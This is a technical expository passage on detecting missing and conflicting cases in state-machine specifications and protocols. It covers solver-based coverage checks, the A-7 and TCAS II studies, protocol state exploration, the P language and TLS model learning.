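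Most of the disagreement in the review was about the comment that accompanies an empty default. The first draft supplied a standard sentence, "only handle a subset of the possible cases". Stabellini argued that reviewers would check whether it was true each time. Jan Beulich objected that it would encourage people to add it mechanically, and Bertrand Marquis agreed that they might. Under the final version, developers should instead give a reason and, when possible, a more detailed explanation.

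A missing case can also be hidden when the code names every case. A developer who gets three warnings about low battery can remove them in a minute by adding the new label to the nearest group. In the code above, that would make a paused agent wait, which is probably right, but in the code for Working, the nearest group might be the one for start and resume.

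## How can missing cases be found by checking one state at a time?

A compiler finds a missing case in a `switch` by comparing the labels with a list of possible values. Guards need a different check because a condition such as "temperature below 60" covers many values, and several conditions together can still leave some out. A program can find the missing values by turning one state's guards into a logical formula and searching for values that make every guard false. Heitmeyer and colleagues mention an early example, DETRAN, a 1960s tool that checked decision tables for missing and conflicting cases and could translate them into Fortran or Cobol.

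### The coverage check step by step

For each state and event, the check works as follows:

1. Collect the guards *g*₁ to *g*ₙ on the transitions that the event can trigger in that state. Leave out any else branch, which would make the check pass automatically.
2. Write a formula *D* for the domain assumptions, meaning the values each variable can have and any fixed relations between variables.
3. Form the OR of the guards, *g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ, which is true whenever at least one guard is true.
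4. Ask a solver whether any values satisfy *D* ∧ ¬(*g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ).
5. If the solver finds such values, they are a missing case. If it proves that there are none, the guards cover everything that *D* allows.

Suppose the pausing agent runs a motor and reads the motor's temperature, *x*, along with every observation. In Working+start, it works if *x* < 60 and halts if *x* > 60. The author assumes that *x* is a whole number from 0 to 150, so the solver receives this formula:

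(0 ≤ *x* ≤ 150) ∧ ¬(*x* < 60 ∨ *x* > 60)

The second part is true only if *x* is at least 60 and at most 60, so the solver returns *x* = 60. To check for other missing values, the author can add the condition *x* ≠ 60 and run the solver again. It finds no solution, so 60 is the only missing value.

A pair with no transitions needs no special treatment. The OR of an empty list of guards is false, so its negation is true and every value that *D* allows is a missing case. The check therefore reports the pausing agent's four blank cells as well as gaps inside filled ones.

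The result depends on *D*. The guards *x* ≤ 59 and *x* ≥ 60 cover every whole number, but if the sensor reports fractions, the solver can return 59.5 as a missing case. The guards *x* ≤ 60 and 60 < *x* ≤ 150 pass the check if *D* stops at 150, but if *D* includes every number that fits in one byte, the solver can return 255. Lutz's advice, in effect, is that *D* should include the possible values of a variable, not just the allowable ones.

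### Conflicts, cost and the absence of a search

The same solver can check disjointness. For each pair of guards *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ that lead to different results, it searches for values that satisfy *D* ∧ *g*ᵢ ∧ *g*ⱼ. Any solution is a situation with two conflicting instructions. A state with *n* guards for an event has at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check.

One slip can cause both kinds of error. In the reactor controller from the SCR example, when the pressure is too low, safety injection is off if an operator has overridden it and on if an operator has not. Heitmeyer and colleagues show what happens if someone leaves out the "not", so that both conditions read "overridden". The OR of the two conditions is then "overridden", so the coverage check finds a missing case when nobody has overridden injection, which is when the reactor needs coolant. The AND is also "overridden", so the table requires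 injection to be both on and off when an operator has overridden it.

Either check can take exponential time in the worst case. A formula with *n* independent yes-or-no conditions has 2ⁿ combinations of answers, and no known method is fast on every formula. The formulas are usually small, because each contains only the guards for one state and event.

The checker also doesn't need to explore the agent's possible runs. If every state has a response to every input that *D* allows, the agent will have a response in every state it reaches, since each response leads to another state that has passed the same check. The amount of work therefore depends on the length of the specification, not on the number of ways its parts can combine. The A-7 requirements, for example, contain three state machines that operate side by side, with 18, 7 and 23 modes. Checking one mode at a time means checking 18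 + 7 + 23 = 48 modes, while a search through the machines' joint states might have to visit 18 × 7 × 23 = 2,898 combinations, not counting the values of other variables.

The disadvantage is that the checker treats every state as reachable and every combination of values that *D* allows as possible there. It will therefore report a gap in a state that no run can reach.

### Seventeen missing cases in the A-7 requirements

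Heitmeyer and colleagues tried their checker on a revised version of the A-7 requirements that two teams had already reviewed. One team was a group of computer scientists at the US Naval Research Laboratory, including one of the checker's developers, and the other was the engineers who maintained the aircraft's flight program.

The checker examined 36 condition tables with a total of 98 rows and reported 19 errors. Seventeen of these were real, all of them missing cases, and they affected 11 of the tables.

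| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The variable Slewing has three values, and the table covers two | 9 |
| The mode GRTest has several submodes, and the table omits some | 4 |
| The table covers three steering phases, but the revised document has four | 3 |
| Two conditions, partly about distances, do not cover every case | 1 |

*Consistency Checks for SCR-Style Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer and Labaw, 1993) describes the first of these in more detail. "Slewing" generally means swinging a device or a marker on a display to a new position. The tables specified what should happen before and after slewing, but not during it. The steering errors arose because someone added a fourth phase without updating every table that depended on the list of phases, which is the same mistake as forgetting a member of an enumeration.

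In 16 of the 17 errors, the author had left out a value or a submode from a short list. Two teams of experts missed these errors, and Heitmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because a reviewer has to know all the values a variable can take to notice that one is missing, whereas both conditions in a conflict appear in the table. The A-7 document listed the possible values elsewhere or, in several cases, not at all. This explanation is plausible, but the count includes only errors that survived review, so it doesn't show that authors create more gaps than conflicts.

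The errors were also in the document, not necessarily in the aircraft. The existing flight program did something in each of these cases, but the experiment did not compare its behaviour with the tables.

In a second experiment, the checker examined the three mode transition tables, which have 700 rows. It looked only for conflicts, because under SCR's "otherwise" rule an unlisted event leaves the mode unchanged. It found 57 conflicts, 54 in the table for weapons modes and three in the table for alignment, navigation and testing. In one of those three, the aircraft's Doppler radar becomes available while it is navigating by its inertial system at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees. If certain other conditions hold, one rule sends the system to a mode for realigning its instruments in flight, and another sends it to a mode that combines Doppler and inertial navigation.

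Heitmeyer and colleagues think many of the 57 conflicts are undoubtedly errors, but a few probably involve events that cannot happen. An earlier version of the tool used the same method but reported fewer conflicts, because it looked for only one in each comparison. Since the tool did not check these tables for coverage, the experiment does not show how many events their authors forgot.

The analysis took 245 seconds on a workstation of the time, with 45 seconds spent checking syntax and types, 30 on the condition tables and 170 on the mode transition tables. The tool compared 4,319 pairs of events for the mode transition tables, but 2,628 were trivial and only the other 1,691 needed the logical procedure. The pairs contained 5.7 conditions on average and never more than 18. Even 18 independent conditions have only 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, so the exponential worst case did not matter here.

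Reviewers of the shutdown system for Canada's Darlington nuclear plant did the same checks by hand, looking for missing and conflicting cases in documents weighing 40 kilograms. The certification effort that included this review cost more than $40 million. David Parnas, a computer scientist involved in the work, observed that these simple checks took up too much of the reviewers' energy and distracted them from harder questions about safety. A tool would save less than a comparison with 245 seconds suggests, because most of the money presumably went on other things and someone must write a document in a formal notation before a tool can check it.

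### The state ASL-1 in TCAS II

Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson applied similar checks to large parts of the TCAS II specification in *Completeness and Consistency in Hierarchical State-Based Requirements* (1996). The specification is written in RSML, where each guard is an *AND/OR table*, which resembles a decision table without the actions. A guard is true if at least one column of its table matches.

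The checker tests coverage and disjointness for each state and event. RSML allows nested states and machines that run in parallel, but Heimdahl and Leveson could still divide the analysis into small problems without building every combination of states.

One gap was in ASL-1, one of several states that record the system's sensitivity level, which affects how early it warns the pilots. Under some conditions, the specification allowed no transition out of ASL-1 and also lacked the transition from ASL-1 to itself that RSML requires when the state should stay the same. An independent team had already reviewed the specification, but it had examined when the system should leave ASL-1 and not when it should stay there.

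The repair made the system stay in ASL-1 under the missing conditions. A language that keeps the current state whenever no rule applies would have given the same result without anyone noticing the gap. If programmers had read the blank as "stay", the omission would not have affected the aircraft either. The case is therefore weak evidence that completeness checks prevent accidents.

The ASL-1 case is better evidence about the review than about whether staying in the same state is right in general. A competent team had left a whole category of behaviour unexamined, and the checker's output revealed it. Staying turned out to be right in ASL-1, but for the pausing agent it is safe after a fault in Paused and dangerous after a fault in Idle. A coverage check reports these two gaps in the same way, so someone who knows the application has to tell them apart.

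### Where spurious reports come from

A checker may also report combinations that cannot occur. These *spurious reports* arise when the checker lacks information about the conditions that their author has. The simplest checkers replace each condition with a letter and treat the letters as independent. Suppose an agent works if *x* < 60 and halts if *x* ≥ 60. The checker replaces these conditions with *p* and *q*, so their OR is *p* ∨ *q*, which is false when both letters are false. It reports this combination as a missing case, although every number is either below 60 or at least 60.

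Variables with a list of named values cause the same problem. If a battery can be low, medium or high, and each value has its own letter, the three letters have eight combinations of true and false, but only three describe a real battery. With five variables of four values each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 real combinations, but the 20 letters that represent them have 2²⁰, or more than a million.

An author may also use a named function, such as "the intruder is a threat", as shorthand for a long condition defined elsewhere. If the checker does not expand the definition, it cannot detect that this condition rules out another.

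The two spurious reports for the A-7's condition tables were of the second kind. The tables used three values to describe the combined settings of two devices. The tool handled only yes-or-no variables, so it could not determine that these three values were the only ones. Its developers confirmed by hand that they were.

Czerny and Heimdahl, in *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements*, sort spurious reports into four classes according to the contradiction that the checker has missed:

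- **Simple contradictions** between two conditions, such as *x* − *y* > 1200 and *x* ≤ 1200 + *y*, or between two named values of one variable.
- **Chains of linear conditions**, such as *i* > *j*, *j* > *k* and *i* − *k* < 0. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three.
- **Non-linear conditions**, such as *z*² < *x*/*y* and *z*² ≥ *x*/*y*.
- **Missing facts** about the rest of the state machine or the system's environment.

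A program that can reason about arithmetic will remove most reports in the first two classes and some in the third. No program can remove reports in the fourth class by reasoning alone, because the formula doesn't contain the fact that would rule them out.

### Four million reports and one missing fact

Czerny and Heimdahl combined two methods to deal with these reports. The first uses *binary decision diagrams*, which represent a formula as a graph that tests one condition at a time and ends in "true" or "false". For a fixed order of conditions, equivalent formulas have the same reduced diagram, so a tautology always reduces to "true". This method is fast and automatic, but by itself it treats conditions as independent of one another. The second uses PVS, a theorem prover that can handle arithmetic and data types but is slower and may need help from a person. The analyst usually tries the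 diagrams first and passes the resulting reports to PVS if there are too many to read.

In TCAS II, for example, an aircraft classed as "proximate traffic" can move to "other traffic", meaning it is no longer close, or to "threat", meaning the pilots must take evasive action. The guards on these two transitions should never both be true, but the first analysis reported more than four million combinations in which they were.

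Nearly all of the reported conflicts arose because the checker treated two related conditions as unrelated. An input variable records whether the other aircraft is reporting its altitude, and a small state machine tracks this with the states Yes, Lost and No. Whenever the variable is true, the machine must be in Yes. Czerny and Heimdahl added this relation, switched on procedures for simple reasoning about conditions, and ran the diagrams again, and the analysis found no conflicts. PVS had run on the original guards for more than a day before they stopped it, but with the added relation it proved the guards consistent in 44.87 seconds.

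Czerny and Heimdahl also checked 14 pairs of guards from two other states. Five pairs passed on the first run. For the other nine, the diagrams produced between 4 and 403 reports per pair, which PVS reduced to between 1 and 46. The remaining reports looked genuine, so they sent them to the specification's maintainers, who replied that in their version of RSML, a transition out of an outer state overrides one out of a state inside it. Under this rule, none of the guards conflicted.

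These examples concern conflicts, but an analysis that lacks relevant facts also reports spurious missing cases in the same way. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, which describes Heimdahl and Czerny's experience with the TCAS II specification, concludes that analysts often need theorem proving to avoid many spurious reports of conflicts or missing cases.

Each added fact becomes part of *D*, so a false one can hide a real gap. For example, if the author of the pausing agent adds "faults occur only while the agent is working", the checker will stop reporting Idle+fault and Paused+fault. If two added facts contradict each other, no values satisfy *D*, so the solver never finds a missing case and every table passes. An analyst can catch a contradiction by first using the solver to check that some values satisfy *D* alone, but catching a false fact requires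 someone who knows the equipment.

### SMT solvers and rules that refer to the past

Today's checkers can automate much of this reasoning with an *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories"). It combines a search over true and false values with procedures for subjects such as arithmetic. For the guards *x* < 60 and *x* ≥ 60, the search may first try setting both to false. The arithmetic procedure finds that no number makes both false, so the search excludes that combination. When no combinations are left to try, the solver has proved that no case is missing.

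Menghi, Balai and colleagues, in *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, use the SMT solver Z3 in a tool named THEANO. It checks requirements tables written for Simulink, a program that engineers use to model control systems. Simulink has had its own completeness and consistency checks since 2022, but only limited ones for rules that refer to earlier moments. THEANO is for tables with such rules, like this simplified one for a car:

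| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | throttle > 0 | speed = previous speed + throttle |
| 2 | previous speed = 160 | speed < 160 |
| 3 | throttle < 0 | speed < previous speed |

No rule applies when the throttle is exactly zero, unless the previous speed was 160. The table also has a conflict when the previous speed was 160 and the throttle is positive, because the first rule requires a speed above 160 and the second requires a speed below 160.

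Menghi and colleagues define completeness and consistency somewhat differently from Heitmeyer and colleagues. A table is complete if, for every output variable, at least one rule that mentions that variable always applies. This catches half-written rules: if the pausing agent's action and next state were both outputs, the sentence "If a fault occurs while the agent is paused, it waits" would leave the next state uncovered. A table is consistent if, for every sequence of inputs, some sequence of outputs obeys all the rules. Two guards may therefore be true together if the requirements they trigger are compatible, as "speed = 1" and "speed is at least 1" are.

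No program can decide completeness for every table of this kind. Menghi and colleagues prove this with a table whose only rule has the guard *A* ≠ 0, where *A* is a polynomial with whole-number variables. The table has a gap exactly when the equation *A* = 0 has a solution, and mathematicians have proved that no method can determine this for all such equations. Even a single guard can be very hard to check. The guard *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ ≠ 42 was true for every combination of whole numbers anyone had tried until 2019, when a large computer search found an exception. Completeness is decidable for tables that do not refer to the past and whose guards only add variables, multiply them by constants and compare the results.

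THEANO can reason about runs of any length or only about runs up to a fixed number of steps, the *bound*. Menghi and colleagues found no public collection of suitable tables, so they wrote four and made 40 versions of each by varying a threshold from 50 to 2,000. They ran THEANO on all 160 versions, with a two-hour limit for each. The results with a bound were as follows.

| Family of 40 tables | Complete? | Consistent? | Result for completeness | Result for consistency |
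|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | found the gap | found the conflict |
| 2 | yes | no | confirmed | found the conflict |
| 3 | no | yes | found the gap | no answer |
| 4 | yes | yes | confirmed | no answer |

THEANO reached each result shown in the table in at least 98 percent of runs. The completeness checks took at most 17 seconds, and finding a conflict took less than three minutes. But THEANO never confirmed within two hours that a consistent table was consistent. When Menghi and colleagues lowered the threshold to 10, THEANO sometimes succeeded, but one successful run took 100 minutes. Without a bound, it confirmed that nearly all the complete tables were complete, in less than a second on average, but gave no answer about the incomplete ones or about consistency.

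Consistency is harder to check partly because the solver can find a gap from one run and one moment at which no rule applies, whereas to find a conflict it needs inputs for which *every* possible sequence of outputs breaks a rule. To confirm consistency, it has to show that no such inputs exist.

The good results with a bound also depended on choosing the bound well. In families 1 and 2, the output starts at zero, rises by one at a time, and must fall below the threshold after reaching it. The conflict appears only after the output reaches the threshold, so a shorter run would miss it. Menghi and colleagues knew each threshold and set the bound just above it. An engineer with an unfamiliar table might not know what bound to use.

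Checking one step at a time would have avoided some of this work. In families 3 and 4, no two rules ever apply together, and it is always possible to obey the one that does. Menghi and colleagues use this argument to establish that the tables are consistent. A solver could confirm each part of it with a small formula, without following the table through hundreds of steps. For families 1 and 2, a one-step check would report the conflict immediately, by assuming that the previous output equals the threshold. It would report the same conflict even if the output could never get that high, so following the run helps determine whether a reported conflict can happen.

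### Testing machines with infinitely many inputs

Recent testing research also uses guards and SMT solvers, but it often assumes that the machine is complete. In *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, Huang and Peleska (2026) study machines whose transitions have guards and whose outputs are formulas, such as *y* = 2*x*. Their method requires the guards in each state to cover every possible input.

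Such a machine has infinitely many possible inputs, but a tester can check only finitely many. An SMT solver selects inputs that meet two requirements. Wherever two guards overlap, the selection must include an input from the overlap. If two output formulas differ somewhere in the overlap, it must also include an input on which they differ. For example, the input 2 does not distinguish *y* = 2*x* from *y* = *x*², because both give 4.

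One example machine has four states, six guards and five output formulas, and accepts any integer as input. If two machines built from these guards and formulas respond identically to every sequence containing only the inputs −11, −2, 7 and 14, they respond identically to every sequence of integers. When the number of states has an upper limit, a finite set of tests can establish that two such machines respond identically.

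The method does not find missing cases in a specification. For the motor guards *x* < 60 and *x* > 60, the inputs 50 and 70 meet both requirements, since each guard has an input and the guards do not overlap. The value 60 satisfies neither guard, so the requirements do not lead the solver to select it. A tester who used only 50 and 70 would find a response every time. The specification has to pass a coverage check before the tester can rely on the selected inputs.

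Huang and Peleska also describe how an algorithm can learn a model of an unknown machine by experiment. They group the inputs by which branching conditions in the machine's program are true. For the motor, this gives three groups: below 60 degrees, above 60, and exactly 60, where both conditions are false. The experiments would therefore include 60, and the learned model would have a rule recording what the program does there. The model would pass a coverage check even if nobody had decided what the program should do at 60.

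## How can missing cases be found by exploring reachable states?

A check of one state at a time reports every missing pair, including pairs that can never occur. When a machine's inputs come from another machine, most of the reports may be of this kind, because a machine can receive only what the other has sent. Brand and Zafiropulo (1983), in *On Communicating Finite-State Machines*, give a small example with a user and a server:

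| Machine and state | Rules |
|---|---|
| User, Ready | send "request", go to Wait; receive "alarm", go to Register |
| User, Wait | receive "done", go to Ready |
| User, Register | send "acknowledge", go to Ready |
| Server, Idle | receive "request", go to Service; send "alarm", go to Fault |
| Server, Service | send "done", go to Idle |
| Server, Fault | receive "acknowledge", go to Idle |

Each machine has three states and two kinds of incoming message, so the two machines have 12 pairs of a state and an incoming message. Four have a rule, and a local check would report the other eight. Only two of those eight can happen. If the user sends a request just as the server sends an alarm, the alarm arrives while the user is in Wait, and the request arrives while the server is in Fault. The other six are impossible as long as both machines follow their rules. For example, "done" cannot reach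 a user in Ready, because the server sends it only in answer to a request, and the user stays in Wait until "done" arrives.

A message that can arrive in a state with no rule for receiving it is an *unspecified reception*. Brand and Zafiropulo call a protocol *well formed* if it has rules for exactly those receptions that can occur. They make the example well formed by adding two rules: the user stays in Wait when an alarm arrives, and the server stays in Fault when a request arrives. But after such a collision, the user waits forever for "done" and the server waits forever for "acknowledge". A search can find the two missing pairs, but a designer still has to choose responses that let the machines continue.

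### The perturbation method

In the 1970s, researchers at IBM's Zurich laboratory developed programs for finding unspecified receptions. *Towards Analyzing and Synthesizing Protocols* (Zafiropulo, West and colleagues, 1980) describes one that uses the *perturbation method*. For *n* processes, the program stores each *global state*, which consists of the current state of every process and the messages in transit between them, as an *n* × *n* table. The diagonal holds the processes' states, and the cell in row *i* and column *k* holds the queue of messages from process *i* to process *k*.

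The search works as follows:

1. Start with every process in its initial state and every queue empty.
2. From each global state, generate every successor that differs by one step. In one step, a process either sends a message, which joins the end of a queue, or receives the message at the front of a queue.
3. If the message at the front of a queue has no rule in the receiving process's current state, report an unspecified reception.
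4. Discard successors that have already appeared, and repeat until there are no new ones.

The paper demonstrates the method on two processes that exchange numbered messages. In the usual run, process 1 sends message 1 and then message 2. Process 2 moves to state 2 when it receives the first, and it has a rule there for the second. The search also tries the case where process 2 sends something first:

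| Step | State of process 1 | State of process 2 | In transit to process 1 | In transit to process 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Process 2 sends message 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – |
| Process 1 receives message 3 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Process 1 sends message 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 2 |

Process 2 is now in state 1, where it has no rule for message 2. The designer could easily miss this because process 1 can enter its state 1 in two ways, by sending message 1 or by receiving message 3. Process 1 can send message 2 in either case, but process 2 has a rule for it only in the first.

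The same search finds deadlocks. If process 1 sends message 1 while process 2 sends message 3, both processes end up in state 2 with no messages in transit and none to send.

Exploring reachable states also finds rules that no run uses. Process 2 has a rule for receiving message 1 in state 2, but message 1 never arrives in that state. Zafiropulo and colleagues do not treat every unused rule as a mistake, since a designer may have added it to recover from abnormal conditions. They suggest checking the protocol's normal operation first and adding the recovery rules afterwards, so that recovery rules are easy to tell apart from mistakes.

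### Collisions in the X.21 standard

X.21 is an international standard for connecting a terminal to a public data network. In *Automated Validation of a Communications Protocol*, West and Zafiropulo (1978) checked its call setup procedure using a method that preceded the perturbation method. Their program listed the sequences of steps by which each side could leave its initial state and return to it. With one loop limited to three repetitions, it found 153 sequences for each side. It then tested all 153 × 153 = 23,409 pairs to see whether the two sides could carry them out together.

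The program reported 29 errors, and in every one, a side received a signal for which its current state had no rule. They fell into three groups:

- Eight arose when one side became "not ready" while the other was starting a call or becoming "not ready" itself.
- Ten arose when one side cancelled a call while a signal from the other was still on its way.
- Eleven were miscellaneous. Most followed from an earlier collision, and some were not real errors but results of how the program worked.

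The eight errors in the first group are the most convincing. In one of them, the network announces an incoming call just as the terminal goes off-line. X.21's designers had considered collisions, since the standard has a special state for when both sides start a call at once, but they had not provided for this one. West and Zafiropulo thought it could be the more frequent of the two at some terminals, and concluded that it would occur in both of the ways they considered of building the equipment.

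They considered the ten cancellation errors less significant. The standard's diagram allows any signal to be present while a call is being cancelled, so it arguably covers these cases. However, an engineer reading it might not realise that the signal can also change.

None of the errors affected the most common ways of setting up a call. West and Zafiropulo also left out the standard's time limits, which might have ended some of the collisions. The study therefore shows that a published standard had gaps, but not that they caused failures in service. According to Zafiropulo and colleagues, the standards committee took the findings into account in later drafts.

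### Recovery procedures that treat a gap as a malfunction

Some protocols have a catch-all for unexpected messages, which starts a recovery procedure such as resetting the connection. Zafiropulo and colleagues argue that this doesn't make unspecified receptions harmless. The recovery procedure is meant for malfunctions, but an unspecified reception occurs without one, when both processes have followed their rules.

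Suppose a protocol for setting up connections has an unspecified reception that occurs in every attempt. Each attempt triggers the recovery procedure, which abandons the connection as designed, so no connection is ever established.

A similar gap can make error reports misleading. In X.25, a related standard for packet-switched networks, the network could send a signal to clear a call just as the terminal requested a new one. The standard allowed both actions but required the network to classify the collision as a "local procedure error". An engineer seeing this error could not tell whether a terminal had broken the rules or two legitimate messages had crossed. Two other researchers found the problem independently, and the standards group accepted a correction.

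### Rules for adding the missing receptions

Zafiropulo and colleagues also describe a program that prevents unspecified receptions while a designer builds a protocol for two processes. Whenever the designer lets one process send a new message, the program finds every state in which the other process could receive it. It adds those receptions and prompts the designer for the state that follows each one.

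The program uses three *production rules*. In each of them, *e* is the new message:

1. If the sender transmits *e* directly after *receiving* a message *x*, the other process must be able to receive *e* in the state it entered when it sent *x*. It must also be able to receive *e* in any state it can reach from there by sending further messages.
2. If the sender transmits *e* directly after *sending* *x*, the other process must be able to receive *e* in every state it can enter by receiving *x*, and in any state it can reach from there by sending messages.
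3. The third rule concerns collisions, in which two messages cross because each process sends one before receiving the other's. If the sender's message *x* collides with an incoming message *w*, and the sender transmits *e* directly after receiving *w*, the other process can receive *e* only after it has both sent *w* and received *x*.

Applying the first rule would have revealed the gap in the numbered example. Process 1 can send message 2 directly after receiving message 3, so process 2 must be able to receive message 2 in state 1, which it entered when it sent message 3. The example was missing the rule for that reception.

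The paper proves that the rules add every reception that can occur and no others. The proof is useful because intuition is unreliable here. Zafiropulo published an earlier version of the rules in 1978 that turned out to be incomplete. When the researchers used the program to redesign part of X.25, the program required a response to the collision between clearing and calling as soon as the design made that collision possible.

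### State explosion and undecidability

Exploring global states takes much more work than checking each process's states separately. Suppose two processes have ten states each, and each can send five kinds of message. A local check examines 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 state-message pairs. If each process has one queue that holds up to three messages, each queue has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 possible contents, so there are up to 10 × 10 × 156 × 156 = 2,433,600 global states. Each extra process multiplies this number by its number of states and by the number of possible contents of its queues, a growth known as *state explosion*.

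If the queues have no limit, the search may never end. Zafiropulo and colleagues give an example in which one process can send two messages for each one it receives, while the other replies to every message. The number of messages in transit can then grow forever, although each process has only a few states.

Brand and Zafiropulo report a stronger result, that no program can decide for every protocol whether a given reception can occur. Processes with unlimited queues can use them as memory and so imitate any computer program. A designer could write a protocol in which one process sends the message "finished" only if the imitated program ends. Deciding whether "finished" can ever arrive would then require deciding whether the program ends, which no method can do for all programs.

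The question is decidable if every queue has a limit, or if there are only two processes and only one of their queues is unlimited. A tool can therefore impose a limit, but its result covers only runs in which the queues stay within that limit. Designers can also keep the queues short, for example by requiring every loop in which a process sends something to include a reception that involves no collision. At that moment the other process has received everything sent to it, so the queue is empty once in every loop.

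### The P language

These early tools checked a design, which programmers then had to turn into code by hand. *P* (Desai, Gupta and colleagues, 2013) describes a programming language in which one program serves as both the design and the code. A compiler turns a P program into C code, and a checker explores the same program's states.

A P program consists of state machines that send each other events, and each machine has a queue of incoming events. For every event that can arrive in a state, the programmer has to choose one of three options:

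- **Handle it**, by changing state or running some code.
- **Ignore it**, by explicitly naming an action that does nothing.
- **Defer it**, which leaves the event in the queue while the machine takes the next one.

If a machine takes an event from its queue in a state that has none of these, the checker reports an unhandled event. The programmer represents the environment with *ghost machines*, which the checker includes but the compiler leaves out of the finished program.

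The paper's main example is an elevator door. The table shows three of the controller's states and three of its events.

| State | Command to open | Command to close | Report that the door has opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | go to Opening | ignore | no rule |
| Opening | ignore | defer | go to Opened |
| Opened | stop the door's timer | defer | no rule |

The ghost machine that models the user can send open and close commands at any time. The search therefore finds runs in which the user presses "open" while the door is already opening, and the programmer has to specify a response. The controller ignores this command because it is already opening the door. It cannot yet carry out a close command, so it defers that command in Opening and Opened and acts on it in a later state, when the door may close.

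Exploring reachable states does not flag the two blanks in the last column, because the ghost machine for the door signals that the door has opened only after receiving a command to open it, and the controller sends that command only when it enters Opening. A local check would flag both.

A programmer could stop the checker from reporting missing cases by deferring every event in every state. Desai and colleagues therefore also require that no event stay in a queue forever, provided every machine keeps getting its turn to run. This is a *liveness* requirement, meaning that something must eventually happen. Programmers can make exceptions, such as for low-priority events that more urgent ones may delay indefinitely. The paper's overview describes this check as part of the verifier, but its section on testing leaves it to future work, so the 2013 results probably do not depend on it.

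The liveness requirement allows a programmer to *ignore* every event in every state, because an ignored event leaves the queue. In P, the pausing agent's author could mark a fault in Idle as ignored, and both checks would pass even though ignoring the fault is unsafe. Unlike a default branch, an ignore rule names the state and the event, so a reviewer can see it.

### Results from the Windows 8 USB driver

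Microsoft used P for the core of the USB software in Windows 8. The part that manages USB hubs receives events from the operating system, from other drivers and from devices that may be faulty or switched off. The P programs for this part were large:

| Machine | States | Transitions | Global states explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 196 | 361 | 5.9 million | 2.5 hours |
| Port, USB 3.0 | 295 | 752 | 1.5 million | 3.5 hours |
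| Port, USB 2.0 | 457 | 1,386 | 2.2 million | 5.5 hours |
| Device | 1,919 | 4,238 | 1.2 million | 5.5 hours |

The checker helped the engineers find and fix more than 300 bugs, most of them caused by events that they had not expected in a particular state. The engineers were specialists who knew the old driver, so this is good evidence that people overlook such cases even in a system they understand well. The new driver also had far fewer synchronisation problems than the old one and recognised a new device 30 percent faster on average. The evidence about reliability in use is weaker, however, because the new driver had been on the market for only about a month and its design also differed in other ways, such as doing less of its work in blocking steps.

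P programs can have an unlimited number of states, so the checker also needs a limit. By default, it follows chains of cause and effect, so a machine that has just received an event tends to run next. The user sets how many times the search may depart from this order. In tests on three smaller programs, at most two departures were enough to find the bugs in faulty versions, while exploring every state took about 12 departures. This suggests that a search can find many bugs long before it is complete, although three programs are a small sample.

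Amazon now uses P as well, mainly to check designs. p-org, the project that maintains the language, reports on its *Case Studies* page that teams at Amazon Web Services have applied P to storage, database and computing services, including S3, DynamoDB and EC2. p-org also offers PeasyAI, which uses AI to generate P machines, specifications and test programs from design documents. This reduces the work of writing a model, but if PeasyAI writes the models of both the system and its environment, a wrong assumption in the design document can end up in both.

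### Learning what running code does

Many systems have no state-machine model to explore. *Model learning* can produce one from the running code. An engineer chooses a list of inputs, called the *alphabet*, and writes an adapter that translates them into real messages. A learning program then sends sequences of these inputs, resets the system after each sequence, and builds a Mealy machine that matches all the responses. It tests this machine against the code with further sequences and revises the machine whenever their outputs differ.

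The learned machine has an entry for every pair, whether or not anyone decided on the response, so a person still has to compare it with the specification.

De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, applied this method to TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. A TLS connection begins with a *handshake*, in which the two sides agree on keys. Each side then sends a ChangeCipherSpec message to announce that it will encrypt everything it sends from then on, and a Finished message so the other side can check that nobody has altered the handshake.

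The models learned from nine TLS implementations were all different, and the server models had between 6 and 16 states. The TLS standards describe the protocol in English and leave much of the error handling open, so each group of developers completed the same partial specification in its own way. In the NSS library, certain messages sent before the handshake began left the connection open but permanently unresponsive. The standard does not explicitly specify what a server should do in that case.

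Most of the differences were harmless variations in error messages, but de Ruiter and Poll found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations:

- **Java's TLS library** accepted a Finished message from a client that had never sent ChangeCipherSpec. The server then encrypted its own data but accepted unencrypted data from the client, while the applications on both sides would have believed that the connection was secure.
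- **GnuTLS** accepted a "heartbeat", a message for keeping a connection alive, in the middle of the handshake. This erased the server's record of the earlier messages, which it needed for the final check. An attacker who made both sides erase their records at the same moment could have bypassed the check, though the timing would have been difficult.
- **OpenSSL** accepted an extra ChangeCipherSpec after the handshake and then used the same keys in both directions, instead of separate ones.

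In the GnuTLS model, the flaw appeared as a second set of states alongside the normal ones. The model of a later version without the flaw had seven states instead of 12. *A messy state of the union* describes another team's tests of TLS implementations at about the same time, using sequences based on a handwritten model. That team also found the Java flaw, and reported that unexpected transitions in many implementations had stayed hidden for years.

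Model learning cannot find a response to an input that is missing from the alphabet. De Ruiter and Poll had to remove heartbeats from the alphabet for OpenSSL, because it stored heartbeats that arrived during the handshake and answered them afterwards, and no finite machine can count an unlimited number of stored messages. The final test also guarantees a correct model only if the real system has at most a certain number more states than the model, which was two in this study. The method would miss a back door that opens after someone sends the same message 100 times.

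Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, extended the approach from programs in a laboratory to servers on the Internet. These servers can respond inconsistently because of network delays or because different machines share one address. When responses to a sequence differed, the learning program sent the sequence seven times and used the most common response. The researchers tried 7,337 domains and obtained 1,304 models, with up to 39 states and alphabets of 40 to 60 inputs.

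To analyse so many models, they wrote a program that marks the transitions belonging to a correct handshake and those that end the connection, then reports the rest as suspicious. In 465 of the 1,304 models, the server ignored a message it should not have received at that point. This is often harmless, but in 11 models the server accepted two opening messages and left the first out of the final integrity check, even though both affected the connection's settings. An attacker could therefore have added settings without the user's software noticing. The domains all belonged to organisations that offer rewards for reporting security flaws, so servers elsewhere may well have more problems.

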